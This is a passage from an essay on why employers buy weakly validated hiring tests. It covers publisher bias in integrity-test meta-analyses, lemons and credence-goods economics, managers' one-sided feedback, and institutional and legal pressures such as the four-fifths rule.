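Trim and fill can't prove that a seller hid anything. Small studies might find higher correlations for innocent reasons, such as more careful measurement of performance. But the two vendors with biased manuals tended to print only significant results, so there is little doubt about the direction of the bias, only about its size.

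The trim and fill correction could easily be too small. Selecting for significance makes the funnel lopsided mainly because small studies need a larger correlation to reach significance, about .31 with 40 people but only .11 with 300. If every study had 80 people, as in the example above, there would be no smaller studies to stand out, and trim and fill would probably detect little bias even if the seller had inflated the test's correlation from .10 to .27.

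Four vendors are also too few to show how common the practice is. The results are better evidence that sellers differ a lot, because two companies printed data that looked roughly complete even though they had the same incentives as the other two.

### The dispute over integrity tests

The largest collection of evidence on integrity tests relied heavily on the companies that sold them. For *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) contacted the publishers and test authors for all 43 integrity tests they knew to be in use in the United States, and for some others they found later. They gathered 665 validity coefficients, of which 247 came from published studies and reviews. Some publishers sent computer printouts of results that nobody had written up. When the two people coding the data disagreed about a study, the researchers asked the publisher, which resolved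 64 of 73 disagreements. The US Defense Department funded the work, not the test industry.

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) gives .41 as the best estimate of how well integrity tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance, which would make the tests about as good as the best hiring methods. It also found almost no difference in validity between published and unpublished studies (a correlation of −.02).

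This check shows only that journals weren't picking out the best results from the studies the researchers had. Publishers had produced most of the research on both sides of that comparison, and any study a publisher had kept to itself was missing from both. To find out whether publishers report better results than other people do, we have to compare studies by who ran them.

In 2012, Van Iddekinge and colleagues compared publishers' studies of integrity tests with studies by other researchers. They included only studies that met professional standards for validating tests and reported on individual employees. About half came from publishers. The average validity for job performance, corrected for errors in measuring performance, was .15 overall, .27 in publishers' studies and .12 in other researchers' studies.

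Publishers and their allies objected at once. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) made nine complaints, including that the new analysis contained coding errors and implied that publishers' research was biased. They also thought it dwelt too much on job performance, when employers buy these tests to prevent misconduct. This objection has some merit, because the overall validity for misconduct was much higher, at .32. But that average combines the .42 from self-reports with much lower figures from records and other people's reports.

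Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, argued that the analysis covered only part of the available data and included scales that weren't integrity tests. Their stronger objection was that the comparison between publishers and others doesn't hold other things equal. Publishers might study applicants more often, use different outcomes, or have the means to measure performance more carefully. Isolating the effect of who ran a study would require comparing publishers' and outsiders' studies of the same type, and Ones and her colleagues faulted the new analysis for not fully breaking down the data this way. They thought explanations other than bias were likely.

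Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* that the disputed choices made little or no difference to their results. Only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their standards. Some of the types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high figures. Those that used a polygraph examination as the outcome, for example, had produced corrected validities of up to .80. Such a figure shows that the questionnaire agrees with the polygraph, but the employer wanted to know who would steal. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also described their attempts to get studies and other information from their critics.

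Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, then examined why the two analyses disagreed. They compared the studies where the two should have been most alike, those that tested applicants, followed them over time and didn't rely on self-reports. The older analysis had 23 such studies of job performance and the newer one had 24, with roughly 7,000 people in each set. Before any correction, the average correlation was .25 in the older set and .11 in the newer one. Differences in corrections therefore can't explain most of this gap, although corrections are a large part of the argument about hiring tests in general.

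They also could not explain the difference by the rules for excluding studies, or by luck in which studies each team had. Neither team had published a full list of the studies it used with the figure it took from each, so nobody outside the teams could trace the difference. The 2022 revision of the hiring figures averaged the two results (.18 and a recalculated .44, after all corrections) to get .31. Averaging is a reasonable way to fill in a table, but the average is wrong if either analysis is roughly right.

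The gap between .27 and .12 is consistent with selective reporting, and McDaniel's study shows that at least two test companies reported selectively. Other explanations haven't been ruled out, largely because the publishers, and researchers they gave access to, hold the data that could test them. A buyer who has to choose between the two figures should probably lean towards the lower one until the publishers release a complete list of their studies.

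Independent research is also biased, because academics find it easier to publish significant results. *Times are changing, bias isn't* (Siegel, Eder and colleagues) examined how often work psychologists check for this bias, in light of suggestions that some branches of psychology check less than others. The bias means that the .12 could be too high as well. But an academic with no stake in a particular test can make a career by showing that it fails, which would be harder for a publisher's employee.

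The dispute also shows that one set of studies can yield several defensible figures. When Ones and colleagues gave larger studies more weight in their 1992 analysis, the validity for job performance was .31 in studies that followed people over time and .37 in studies that measured everything at once. When they counted every study equally, the order reversed, with figures of .43 and .23. A single study of 9,819 people caused much of the change. The researchers reported both versions and called the question inconclusive, but a brochure writer could truthfully quote only the .43.

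### The trade around a test

The people who pass a validity claim on to buyers may have their own money at stake. The Myers-Briggs Company, for instance, sells a certification course to coaches and trainers who want to use its questionnaire. They earn back the fee by running sessions with the test, so they have a reason to recommend it. The publisher gets income from the course, as well as people who promote the test without being on its staff.

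Lundgren and colleagues (2017) studied how companies in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands chose personality tests for staff training. The training staff who held the budgets often cared more about cost, ease of use or what the company had used before than about validity. Most national psychological associations don't admit them as members, so they often relied on publishers for information about which test to use, and buyers who do this hear about a test's accuracy mainly from its seller.

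Certification has a proper purpose too, since an untrained person can do harm with a personality test. It also lets the publisher spread its warnings. Users of the Myers-Briggs have to agree not to select staff with it, and a company that sold the questionnaire to anyone would have less chance to ask for that agreement. A course can therefore make practitioners more careful about what the test is for while giving them a financial reason not to ask whether it works.

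Keeping an integrity test's scoring key secret helps keep applicants from learning which answers to give, but it also prevents outsiders from studying the test properly. Publishers told the Office of Technology Assessment that disclosure could make their tests less effective and reduce the money they had for research. Independent researchers have generally been able to get the questions and keys for the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a test that clinicians use, so complete secrecy isn't necessary. A publisher could also share a key in confidence with researchers it doesn't employ.

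Most publishers who scored integrity tests themselves sent the buyer a simple verdict, such as "recommend" or "not acceptable", and advised against relying on the test alone. In their marketing, they said that the tests could reduce theft, and cited scientific validation. Few customers had the training to ask what that validation consisted of.

Testimonials are easier to understand and require even less evidence. If 200 shops adopt a worthless test, and losses from theft are as likely to fall as to rise in any year, about 100 shops will see their losses fall. The publisher can then collect sincere letters from the managers whose losses fell most. The real number would probably be higher, because managers tend to buy such a test after an unusually bad year, and an ordinary year usually follows.

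Van Iddekinge's team had left out studies that track a whole workplace's losses over time, and Harris and colleagues wanted reviewers to count them. Such a study is better than a testimonial if the publisher includes every client and compares them with similar shops that didn't buy the test. Without that comparison, the test could get credit for a drop in losses caused by a new manager or better locks.

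### Whether competition rewards honest sellers

In theory, competition could fix much of this. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers might voluntarily reveal even unfavourable information. The seller with the best evidence publishes it. Buyers then assume that sellers who stay silent have worse evidence, so the seller with the second-best evidence does better by publishing too, and so on until only the seller with the worst evidence has nothing to gain by publishing.

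This works only if buyers can check what a seller publishes and notice when something is missing. With employment tests they often can't, because a manual that omits studies can look complete. Suppose two companies sell tests with a true r of .20, and each runs 20 studies of 80 people. One publishes all 20 results, which average about .20, while the other publishes only the eight or nine significant ones, which average about .30. A buyer who compares the averages will choose the second company. A more expert buyer might prefer the longer list and wonder why none of the second company's studies failed, but integrity tests were sold mostly to companies without that expertise.

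Honest sellers can evidently survive, since two of the four vendors in McDaniel's study showed little or no bias. They may have had large customers with psychologists on staff, or employees who took professional standards seriously. But nobody compared the four companies' sales, so we don't know whether honesty helped their business.

Outside criticism seems to have had some effect on integrity-test research. A 1984 review of the field found only seven studies that compared scores with an outcome other than self-reports or polygraph results. A 1989 review by Paul Sackett and two colleagues found 24, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted their view that the quality had improved. Publishers had done nearly all of this work. They could apparently produce better evidence when reviewers kept asking for it, although Sackett's team still could not rule out that "only successes are publicized".

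Buyers could also consult the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, a series of independent reviews of published tests. These reviews name the product, which matters a great deal if honesty is to attract customers. McDaniel and his colleagues left out the four vendors' names, partly to avoid stigmatizing them and partly to ease the article's review. *New issue of Personnel Psychology* calls both reasons weak. The omission protected the two companies with biased manuals and kept the two with clean manuals from using the best independent evidence of their honesty to win customers.

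## Why buyers do not find out from experience

Sellers' flattering figures would matter less if employers could judge a test by using it, as people judge a restaurant by eating there. But employers can't judge an employment test's quality before they pay for it, and they still can't afterwards. Economists have studied both problems.

### A market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In its main example, used cars, buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so they offer the same price for all of them. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars left for sale are worse on average, so buyers offer even less.

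His arithmetic also works for tests. Suppose the cost of supplying a test to a client ranges evenly from $0 to $20,000, because better tests need more research, and each test is worth one and a half times its cost to an employer. Employers can see the price and the brochure's polish but not the accuracy, so all tests sell for the same price. At $20,000 every seller would take part, but the average test would be worth only $15,000, so employers would refuse. At $15,000 the sellers of the best quarter of tests would drop out, and the average remaining test would be worth $11,250. At any price up to $20,000, the average test on offer is worth three quarters of the price, so nobody buys. If employers could see accuracy, every test with any value would find a buyer.

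Employers do buy tests, so this model can't fully explain the market. Akerlof's buyers know the average quality on the market and lower their offers to match, whereas employers seem too trusting. A finished questionnaire also costs almost nothing to copy, so a publisher can keep selling a good one at a low price. The lemons problem probably does more harm earlier, when a publisher decides whether to pay for research. If customers notice an attractive report but can't see accuracy, the publisher may earn more by spending on graphic design than on a validation study.

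Akerlof also listed remedies, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name helps because customers who get a bad product can stop buying that brand, but they first have to notice that the product was bad.

### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality buyers may not learn even by using them. The owner of a used car soon learns whether it is a lemon, but a driver whose car runs again after a repair may never know whether it needed all those new parts. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast credence goods with clothes, which people can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. Some economists use the term more broadly, for any quality that is expensive to judge even after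 purchase, such as whether a fishing crew caught tuna without harming dolphins.

An employer knows that it wants good staff and can see how the people it hired using a test perform. But the test's value is the difference in performance between them and the people the employer would have hired without it, and nobody sees how those others would have done. This makes the test's value hard to judge, though an employer with enough hires could measure it.

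Dulleck and his colleagues tested several possible remedies in an experiment in which 936 people traded as buyers and sellers. Only the seller knew whether a buyer needed the high-quality or the low-quality version of a good. When buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, the market worked little better. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but it didn't make the market more efficient as long as sellers were free to supply inadequate quality. Requiring sellers to provide a version that met the buyer's need helped a great deal.

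Buyers in the experiment could tell when a purchase had failed them, and reputation still had little effect. Employers have less information. One bad hire is almost no evidence about the test's quality, since even a very good test lets some bad hires through.

### What an employer sees after hiring

In the earlier example, 700 of a company's 1,000 applicants are capable, so a worthless test still produces 210 good hires out of 300. The manager who chose them sees seven successes for every three failures, which could easily feel like skill. The company never sees the work of the 490 capable people it turned away.

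*Why don't they learn* (2008), a commentary in the journal *Industrial and Organizational Psychology*, points out that managers probably assume their rejections were correct, which makes the rejections look like a large set of good decisions. It can take a year or more to learn how the people they hired perform, and human resources (HR) staff who hire for other departments may never find out.

Occasionally something forces an organization to observe the people it rejected. In 1979 the Texas legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more students late in the season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of unstructured interviews. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that by the end of medical training and one further year, dropout, academic performance, clinical performance and honours did not differ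 meaningfully between these students and those the school had initially accepted. With only 50 students in one group, the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for those the school had preferred, but it suggests that the interviews added very little.

Most employers can only compare the people they hired, and luck can easily hide the difference between a good test and a bad one. Suppose one employer hires ten people using a worthless test, and another hires ten from the same kind of applicants using a test with a validity of .30. Each hire has a 70% chance of succeeding at the first employer and an 82% chance at the second. About 36% of the time, the first employer will still get at least as many good hires as the second.

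### How many hires it takes

A proper study would correlate test scores with later performance. Power is the chance that such a study finds a statistically significant correlation when a real one exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people needed is approximately:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]² + 3

Here z is the true correlation after the Fisher transformation used earlier. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For r = .20, z is .203 and the answer is 194. The results for three correlations are:

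| True r | Hires needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| .10 | 783 |
| .20 | 194 |
| .30 | 85 |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so weak tests are the hardest to check. A company that hires 20 people a year for a particular job would need almost ten years to check a test with r = .20, and the job might change in the meantime.

These figures assume that hires vary in their scores as much as applicants do. If the company hires the top 30% of scorers, range restriction cuts a correlation of .20 to about .10, and the study needs more than 700 hires. The company could avoid this by giving the test to every applicant and ignoring the scores until the study was over, but few managers would want to pay for a test and then hire people who failed it. Rare outcomes are even harder to study, which matters for tests of whether an AI system will cause serious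 harm.

Most employers are too small to do any of this. *Selection Myths*, by Fisher, Risavy and colleagues, surveyed 453 HR workers in the United States and Canada, and the median employer had 200 staff. A firm that size would have to test almost everyone on its payroll to reach 194 people, which would mean combining jobs as different as accountant and driver.

### How feedback builds confidence

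In a 1978 article in *Psychological Review*, Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people are very confident in judgements that research has shown to be poor. They argued that people judge their own accuracy by outcomes and have difficulty looking for information that could prove them wrong. In their model, confidence depends on experience, on how often people receive positive and negative feedback, and on how much weight they give to each.

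Suppose 70% of applicants would succeed in a job if hired, and a manager chooses among them with a worthless method. After 100 hires, the manager can remember about 70 successes, and after 200, about 140. The success rate hasn't improved, but the manager has more cases to point to. To learn that the method was worthless, the manager would have to know that 70% of the rejected applicants would also have succeeded, and nobody has a record of that.

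If this is right, long experience shouldn't make people better informed about hiring methods. Fisher and colleagues gave participants ten false statements about hiring and counted how many each person recognized as false. The correlation between that count and years in HR was .01. This is only indirect evidence, because someone could be a good judge of applicants and still be wrong about the research.

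Missing outcomes may matter less than this account suggests, though. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) had people make repeated decisions from several cues. Some participants learned the outcome every time, while others learned it only after saying yes, like an employer who sees only the people it hires. The fully informed group did best, but after 300 rounds the difference was small. People can apparently learn a lot from one-sided feedback if they get enough of it quickly. But a manager may make only a few hires a year and wait a year for each outcome, so delay and small numbers probably hinder learning at least as much as not seeing how rejected applicants would have done.

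Complete feedback doesn't always correct a mistaken belief either. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave people a simple probability problem that most of them got wrong by neglecting the base rate. A comparison group faced a version that didn't allow this mistake but offered similar chances to learn. Even after 200 rounds of feedback, the first group had learned slowly and only in part. A manager who starts out sure that interviews reveal character might see many contrary cases without changing their mind.

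### Results that feel accurate

Buyers can also judge a personality test more quickly by taking it themselves and seeing whether the result sounds right. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed how misleading this can be in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). A night-club graphologist had told him that the readings must be scientific because clients confirmed them. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded.

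He gave 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about their hobbies, ambitions and so on. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book. They included claims that the reader tended to be self-critical and had a lot of unused capacity. The students then rated the sketch and the questionnaire from 0 to 5, and marked each statement as true, false or uncertain.

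On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. Of the 39 students, 34 gave the sketch a 4 or 5, and 38 gave the questionnaire a 4 or 5. Students' ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to the number of statements they accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

Forer's sample was a single class, and his statements were vaguer than those in many commercial reports. The students were probably also more willing to believe the sketches because their professor had prepared them. But whatever the test, if readers recognize themselves in its description, that doesn't show the test is good, because a horoscope can produce the same reaction. An HR manager who takes a sample test and is impressed by the profile has learned nothing about whether the test can rank applicants.

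Interviews have a similar problem. Dana and colleagues asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade average for a particular term. They gave the interviewers the other student's earlier grades and told them that these were the best statistical predictor.

In one condition, interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer at random. The interviewee answered yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. In a second condition, the interviewee answered the same type of question truthfully throughout, and in a third, the interviewers could ask anything they liked.

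None of the random interviews broke down. Interviewers rated how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 4, that the interview had given them valuable information. The average was 3.31 with random answers, 3.00 with truthful answers to restricted questions, and 3.12 with free conversation, and the differences weren't significant. The random interviews did begin with ten minutes of honest answers, so they provided some information, but interviewers didn't seem to notice when it stopped.

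The interviews also seemed to make predictions worse. After an interview, the students' predictions correlated with actual grades at .31. Most of the students also predicted grades for someone they hadn't met, using only background information, and those predictions correlated at .61. Earlier grades alone correlated at .65. Dana and colleagues think that irrelevant impressions diluted the useful information.

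This harm is less certain than the false confidence. The interviewees supplied only seven sets of grades between them. In a second study, participants watched interviews instead of conducting them, and the interviews made almost no difference to accuracy. Employers also rarely have one piece of information as good as earlier grades, so an interview has less room to make their predictions worse. In a third study, though, participants said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

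### What managers believe about prediction

Scott Highhouse, in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* (2008), attributes the popularity of interviews to two beliefs that people may not know they hold. The first is that job performance can be predicted almost perfectly. To someone who believes this, a test that leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained looks like a failure, while an interviewer's vague sense of "fit" has no visible error rate. The second is that experience makes people good at judging applicants intuitively.

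He describes a then-unpublished survey of 206 HR professionals by one of his students. By more than three to one, they agreed that tests were an effective way to evaluate candidates. They also agreed, by more than three to one, that they could learn more from an informal discussion and could "read between the lines" to tell whether someone was suitable. A person can hold both opinions by thinking that tests are good and conversation is better. This suggests that teaching managers about the merits of tests won't be enough to make them rely on tests.

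Highhouse and two colleagues found something similar when they asked retail managers to make hypothetical hiring decisions. The managers gave more weight to extraversion than to general mental ability when an interview measured extraversion and a paper test measured ability. When the researchers swapped the methods, the managers gave more weight to ability. They evidently cared more about how the information was obtained than about which trait it described.

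The evidence against intuitive expertise is quite strong. In a 1943 study of students at the University of Minnesota, school rank and an aptitude test together had a correlation of .45 with academic achievement. When counsellors added their own judgement to the same information, the correlation fell to .35. Highhouse cites later reviews that found the same general result for clinicians, parole boards and other experts. No doubt experts sometimes spot a rare but decisive fact that a formula would miss, but the experts in these studies didn't do so often enough to make up for the other errors they introduced.

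His claim about near-perfect prediction is weaker. Fisher and colleagues asked practitioners what percentage of the variation in job performance an employer can predict when hiring. The average answer was 59.6%, which corresponds to a correlation of about .77. The best combination of methods in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary had a correlation of .65, which corresponds to 42% of the variation. So practitioners were much too optimistic, but relatively few gave answers near 100%. They seem to accept that hiring involves luck but to underestimate how much.

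### Why large employers don't settle the question

A company that hires thousands of people a year has a large enough sample to validate its tests and drop the bad ones. Some companies have come close to the ideal validation design by hiring everyone who took an integrity test and recording later thefts. If employers learn so little from experience mainly because they are small, large employers should know more about which tests work.

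Buyers don't appear to learn from experience which assessments work. Fisher and colleagues found no relation between an organization's size and its HR staff's beliefs about hiring methods. More surprisingly, practitioners who reported conducting validity studies did worse than the others on seven of the ten false statements in the survey. They also thought employers could predict 64% of the variation in performance, compared with 56% for the others. About two in five of those who answered the question said they conducted validity studies, which is hard to believe if they meant what psychologists mean by the term. Some may have meant checking whether managers liked the new hires. Also, because all ten statements were false, people who tend to agree with survey statements would have done badly.

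A large company has ordinary reasons not to do the research or share it. It would be paying for a study whose published results would help its competitors. HR managers would be testing their own judgement and might not like the result. If an American employer is accused of discrimination, an unfavourable study could help the other side in court, although the employer may also have to show that its test relates to the job, which is a reason to validate it. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these reasons matters.

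Employers have nevertheless pooled a lot of evidence, because many let researchers study their staff. The samples behind the revised estimate for cognitive ability tests averaged about 100 people each. A single study of that size has only an even chance of detecting a correlation of .20, but hundreds of them together can give a fairly precise average. A small firm can look up the pooled results without doing any research. But these results mostly describe types of test, so they are less help to a buyer choosing between two brands.

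Some assessors have learned from outcomes. Daniel Kahneman worked on a team that evaluated candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The team regularly heard how its candidates had performed, and Clean Language's *The illusion of validity* quotes his conclusion that the team's ability to predict that performance was "negligible". But Kahneman has written that knowing this did little to change how the team judged the next candidate.

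Swiss employers asked for handwritten letters less often over the decades. They may have learned something about graphology, or they may just have got used to typed applications.

Buyers' inability to learn from experience explains a good deal, especially for small firms and for branded tests with little independent research, but it doesn't explain why people ignore evidence they already have. Highhouse cites a 2002 survey in which HR professionals were well aware of the unstructured interview's limitations. He also recounts that the psychologist Paul Muchinsky told a client its test of mechanical comprehension had a validity of .50, which is excellent, and a senior official replied, "I fail to see the basis for your enthusiasm." Highhouse thinks the company might have been more impressed if Muchinsky had compared the figure with about .20 for an unstructured interview, or shown how many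 more good hires the test would produce.

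## What buyers gain from an assessment that does not predict

An employer who knows the evidence against a test may still have a reason to buy it. Boards, courts, applicants and department heads all judge how a company hires. Few of them will see a validity coefficient, but they can see whether the company used a recognized procedure. Sociologists have a theory of why recognized procedures matter, and it can explain such a purchase.

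### Adopting a practice and working around it

The theory comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which proposed that organizations often adopt a procedure because people regard it as the proper way to do things. Meyer and Rowan call such beliefs "rationalized myths". They present the procedure as a technical means to an end, and people take them for granted without checking the results. Most scholars at the time thought that organizations had departments, rules and procedures because these coordinated the work, but field researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and sorted things out informally.

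Meyer and Rowan use hiring as an example. Psychologists develop a theory of how to select staff, professional bodies certify people to apply it, and companies then set up personnel departments to employ those people. Using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", whether or not it works. They also thought that applicants, trustees and government agencies would be more willing to trust an employer that used accepted methods such as personality tests. They call this trust legitimacy, and organizations depend on it for money, staff and protection from criticism.

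The protection is most useful after something goes wrong. Meyer and Rowan describe economic forecasts that perhaps nobody in a company reads or believes. If the plan fails, the manager can cite the forecast as evidence that the decision was prudent. A shop manager who hired a thief could use an integrity test in the same way.

But a procedure that satisfies outsiders can get in the way of the work. Organizations often keep the procedure officially while letting staff work as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. An employer might give every applicant a personality test, file the results, and let the head of department hire whoever made the best impression in the interview.

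An organization in this position has good reason to avoid evaluation. A validation study of the personality test could at best confirm what outsiders already assume, and it might show that the company had been paying for nothing. Outsiders also tend not to ask for one. Meyer and Rowan argue that boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies usually accept credentials at face value because doing so is easier and more predictable than inspecting the work.

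They expected less of this where results are easy to judge. Customers can inspect a car, so a carmaker has less room for ceremony than a school. By the same reasoning, a useless hiring test should last longest where job performance is hard to measure. Employers also learn least from experience in those jobs, so it will often be difficult to tell which of the two explanations applies.

### Why organizations copy one another

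Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), asked why organizations in the same field become so alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, summarize the three pressures they identified:

- **Coercion** comes from a government, a funder or a large customer that can punish those who refuse.
- **Imitation** is common when managers are unsure what to do, and they usually copy organizations that seem successful.
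- **Professional norms** spread because people with the same training take the same ideas to each new employer.

DiMaggio and Powell had seen all three at WNET, a public television station in New York, after the Reagan administration cut its funding. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts that the station needed to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington and took advice from consultants, who recommended replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

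A firm can copy a competitor's hiring test without evaluating it, by assuming that the competitor had a good reason to use it. The exaggerated figures for graphology's popularity could attract customers in this way.

The claim that organizations grow alike is hard to test, because DiMaggio and Powell did not specify which features should converge. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study of American colleges whose programmes became less alike as the field matured. Most researchers have instead studied how particular practices spread, and have found that organizations tend to copy others that are similar to them or prestigious. But a manager might copy a prestigious firm either to look respectable or because such firms often know what they're doing.

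In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as audits spread from finance to medicine, the environment, teaching and technology. He traced it to political demands for accountability. Auditors often can't observe the quality of the work, so they check the organization's system of controls, and the organization produces records for them to check. This reassures the public but may tell them little about whether patients recovered or students learned anything. Certificates for an AI company's management procedures could work in the same way.

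In his book, Power interpreted a trend but did not measure how often audits fail. Maltby (2007) disputed an earlier version of the argument in *There is no such thing as audit society*. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses criticism of his earlier explanation of why these effects persist, and responds with a newer model of how audit trails shape organizations.

### Which reasons predict the use of a hiring method

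In *Choosing how to choose*, Klehe (2004) applies this theory to hiring and describes four pressures on an employer: the long-term gain from choosing better staff, the short-term cost of the method, the law, and the reactions of applicants. These often conflict. The benefits of a structured interview build up over years, but the company must pay to develop it now, and applicants often prefer an unstructured conversation. Interviewers may prefer one too, because it gives them more power over the decision and makes it harder for the personnel department to see how they reached it.

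Employers can also follow expert advice only in part. They can buy a valid test but set the pass mark so low that most people pass, then choose among them on other grounds. Or they can use the name of a respected method loosely. In an assessment centre, for example, trained observers watch candidates do several job-like exercises, but Klehe notes that employers have used the term for assessments lasting anywhere from half a day, with one exercise, to three weeks.

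Klehe's paper contains 16 propositions and no new data. König, Klehe and colleagues (2010) tested several of these ideas in *Reasons for being selective when choosing personnel selection procedures*, which surveyed 506 HR managers in German-speaking Switzerland. The managers reported which methods their organizations had used in the previous 18 months. Each then rated up to two methods that their organization used and up to two that it didn't, from a list of five (semi-structured interviews, ability tests, personality tests, assessment centres and graphology). The ratings covered six beliefs about each method on a five-point scale.

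The researchers then estimated how strongly each belief predicted use when the other five stayed the same, and reported the results as odds ratios. If 31% of employers use a method, which was about the average in their data, the odds of use are .31/.69, or .45. An odds ratio of 3.11 means that a rating one point higher multiplies those odds by 3.11, to 1.40, which corresponds to 58% of employers.

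| Belief about the method, rated one point higher | Odds ratio | Use rises from 31% to |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants react well to it | 3.11 | 58% |
| It costs less time and money | 3.03 | 58% |
| Other employers use it | 2.39 | 52% |
| It predicts job performance | 1.60 | 42% |
| It helps to promote the organization | 1.35 | 38% |
| It is legally safe | 1.24 | 36% |

So managers' beliefs about accuracy did matter, but apparently less than cost, popularity with applicants or what other employers did. The methods in use fit this picture. Ability tests were only slightly more common than graphology, at 18.6% of organizations against 15.8%. (This survey appears to be the source of the 16% figure for Swiss graphology given earlier.)

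The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. Managers who thought a method was accurate also tended to think applicants liked it, so the two beliefs are hard to separate. The estimates also pool all five methods. Semi-structured interviews are familiar and popular and graphology is neither, so some of the large ratios may reflect that contrast. When König and colleagues calculated correlations with use within each method and averaged them, perceived accuracy came second at .26, behind applicants' reactions at .37 and about level with cost and use by others, both at .24 (ignoring sign).

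Managers may also come to think well of whatever they already use. Klehe cites a 1993 European survey in which managers consistently overestimated the validity of their own methods compared with methods they didn't use. A survey at one point in time can't show whether the belief or the use came first.

König and colleagues interpret the results as support for the view that organizations seek legitimacy, which seems too strong. An employer that deters good applicants loses money as well as respect, and cost, an ordinary business concern, was one of the best predictors. Promoting the organization, the reason closest to signalling, was among the weakest. The survey is better evidence that employers care about several things besides accuracy than that they seek legitimacy.

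### What the law asks of a test

American employers have a legal reason to care about validity, but it doesn't apply to every test. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) concerned a power company that had confined Black employees at a North Carolina plant to the lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when the ban on employment discrimination took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the other departments to have a high-school education and pass two general aptitude tests. White employees who had met neither requirement were already doing those jobs satisfactorily. The Supreme Court ruled that if a test disproportionately excludes Black applicants, the employer must show that the test relates to the job, even if the employer had good intentions.

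Four federal agencies turned this into detailed rules, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). If the share of applicants an employer hires from one group is less than four-fifths of the share it hires from the group with the highest rate, officials generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer needs evidence of validity. An employer whose procedure has no adverse impact does not have to conduct a validity study.

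Suppose 1,000 people apply for 300 jobs, 800 of them white and 200 Black. An employer that uses a worthless test unrelated to race will hire about 240 white applicants and 60 Black applicants, or 30% of each group. It passes the four-fifths rule, so it doesn't have to show that the test is valid. Another employer uses an ability test that predicts performance, and hires 264 white applicants (33%) and 36 Black applicants (18%). The Black hiring rate is 55% of the white rate, below the four-fifths threshold, so this employer needs a validity study. The rules exist to protect applicants from unfair exclusion, but a company worried about lawsuits could reasonably conclude that the worthless test was safer.

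A weak test gives an employer little protection if someone challenges it. Under the *Guidelines*, employers could not offer, in place of evidence of validity, a test's reputation, its promotional literature, testimonials or figures on how many employers use it. Enforcement has varied, and an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, although applicants can still sue.

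The law elsewhere can work differently. Klehe cites a 1989 account in which West German courts gave more weight to whether applicants would find a procedure acceptable than to its validity. Legal pressure on hiring methods is low in Switzerland, which may be why legal safety had so little effect in the survey by König and colleagues. American managers might well have rated it more important.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happens when employers decide for themselves how to comply with a vague law. Her 1992 research, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarize it, found that equal-employment law led organizations to change their formal structures and later their practices, but that the organizations also had a lot of influence over what counted as compliance. Personnel specialists recommended measures such as grievance procedures. After these became common, judges began to treat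 them as signs of a fair employer.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this by analysing about a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the existence of a formal procedure, without asking whether it worked. In these cases, a procedure kept for appearance helped the employer win.

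Edelman and her colleagues studied grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and similar arrangements, so their finding doesn't show that courts would accept a hiring test as easily. A policy can also be genuine evidence of fairness even if a judge doesn't examine it closely. The main legal advantage of a weak but neutral hiring test seems to be that nobody has grounds to object to it.

### When a weak tool might be worth its price

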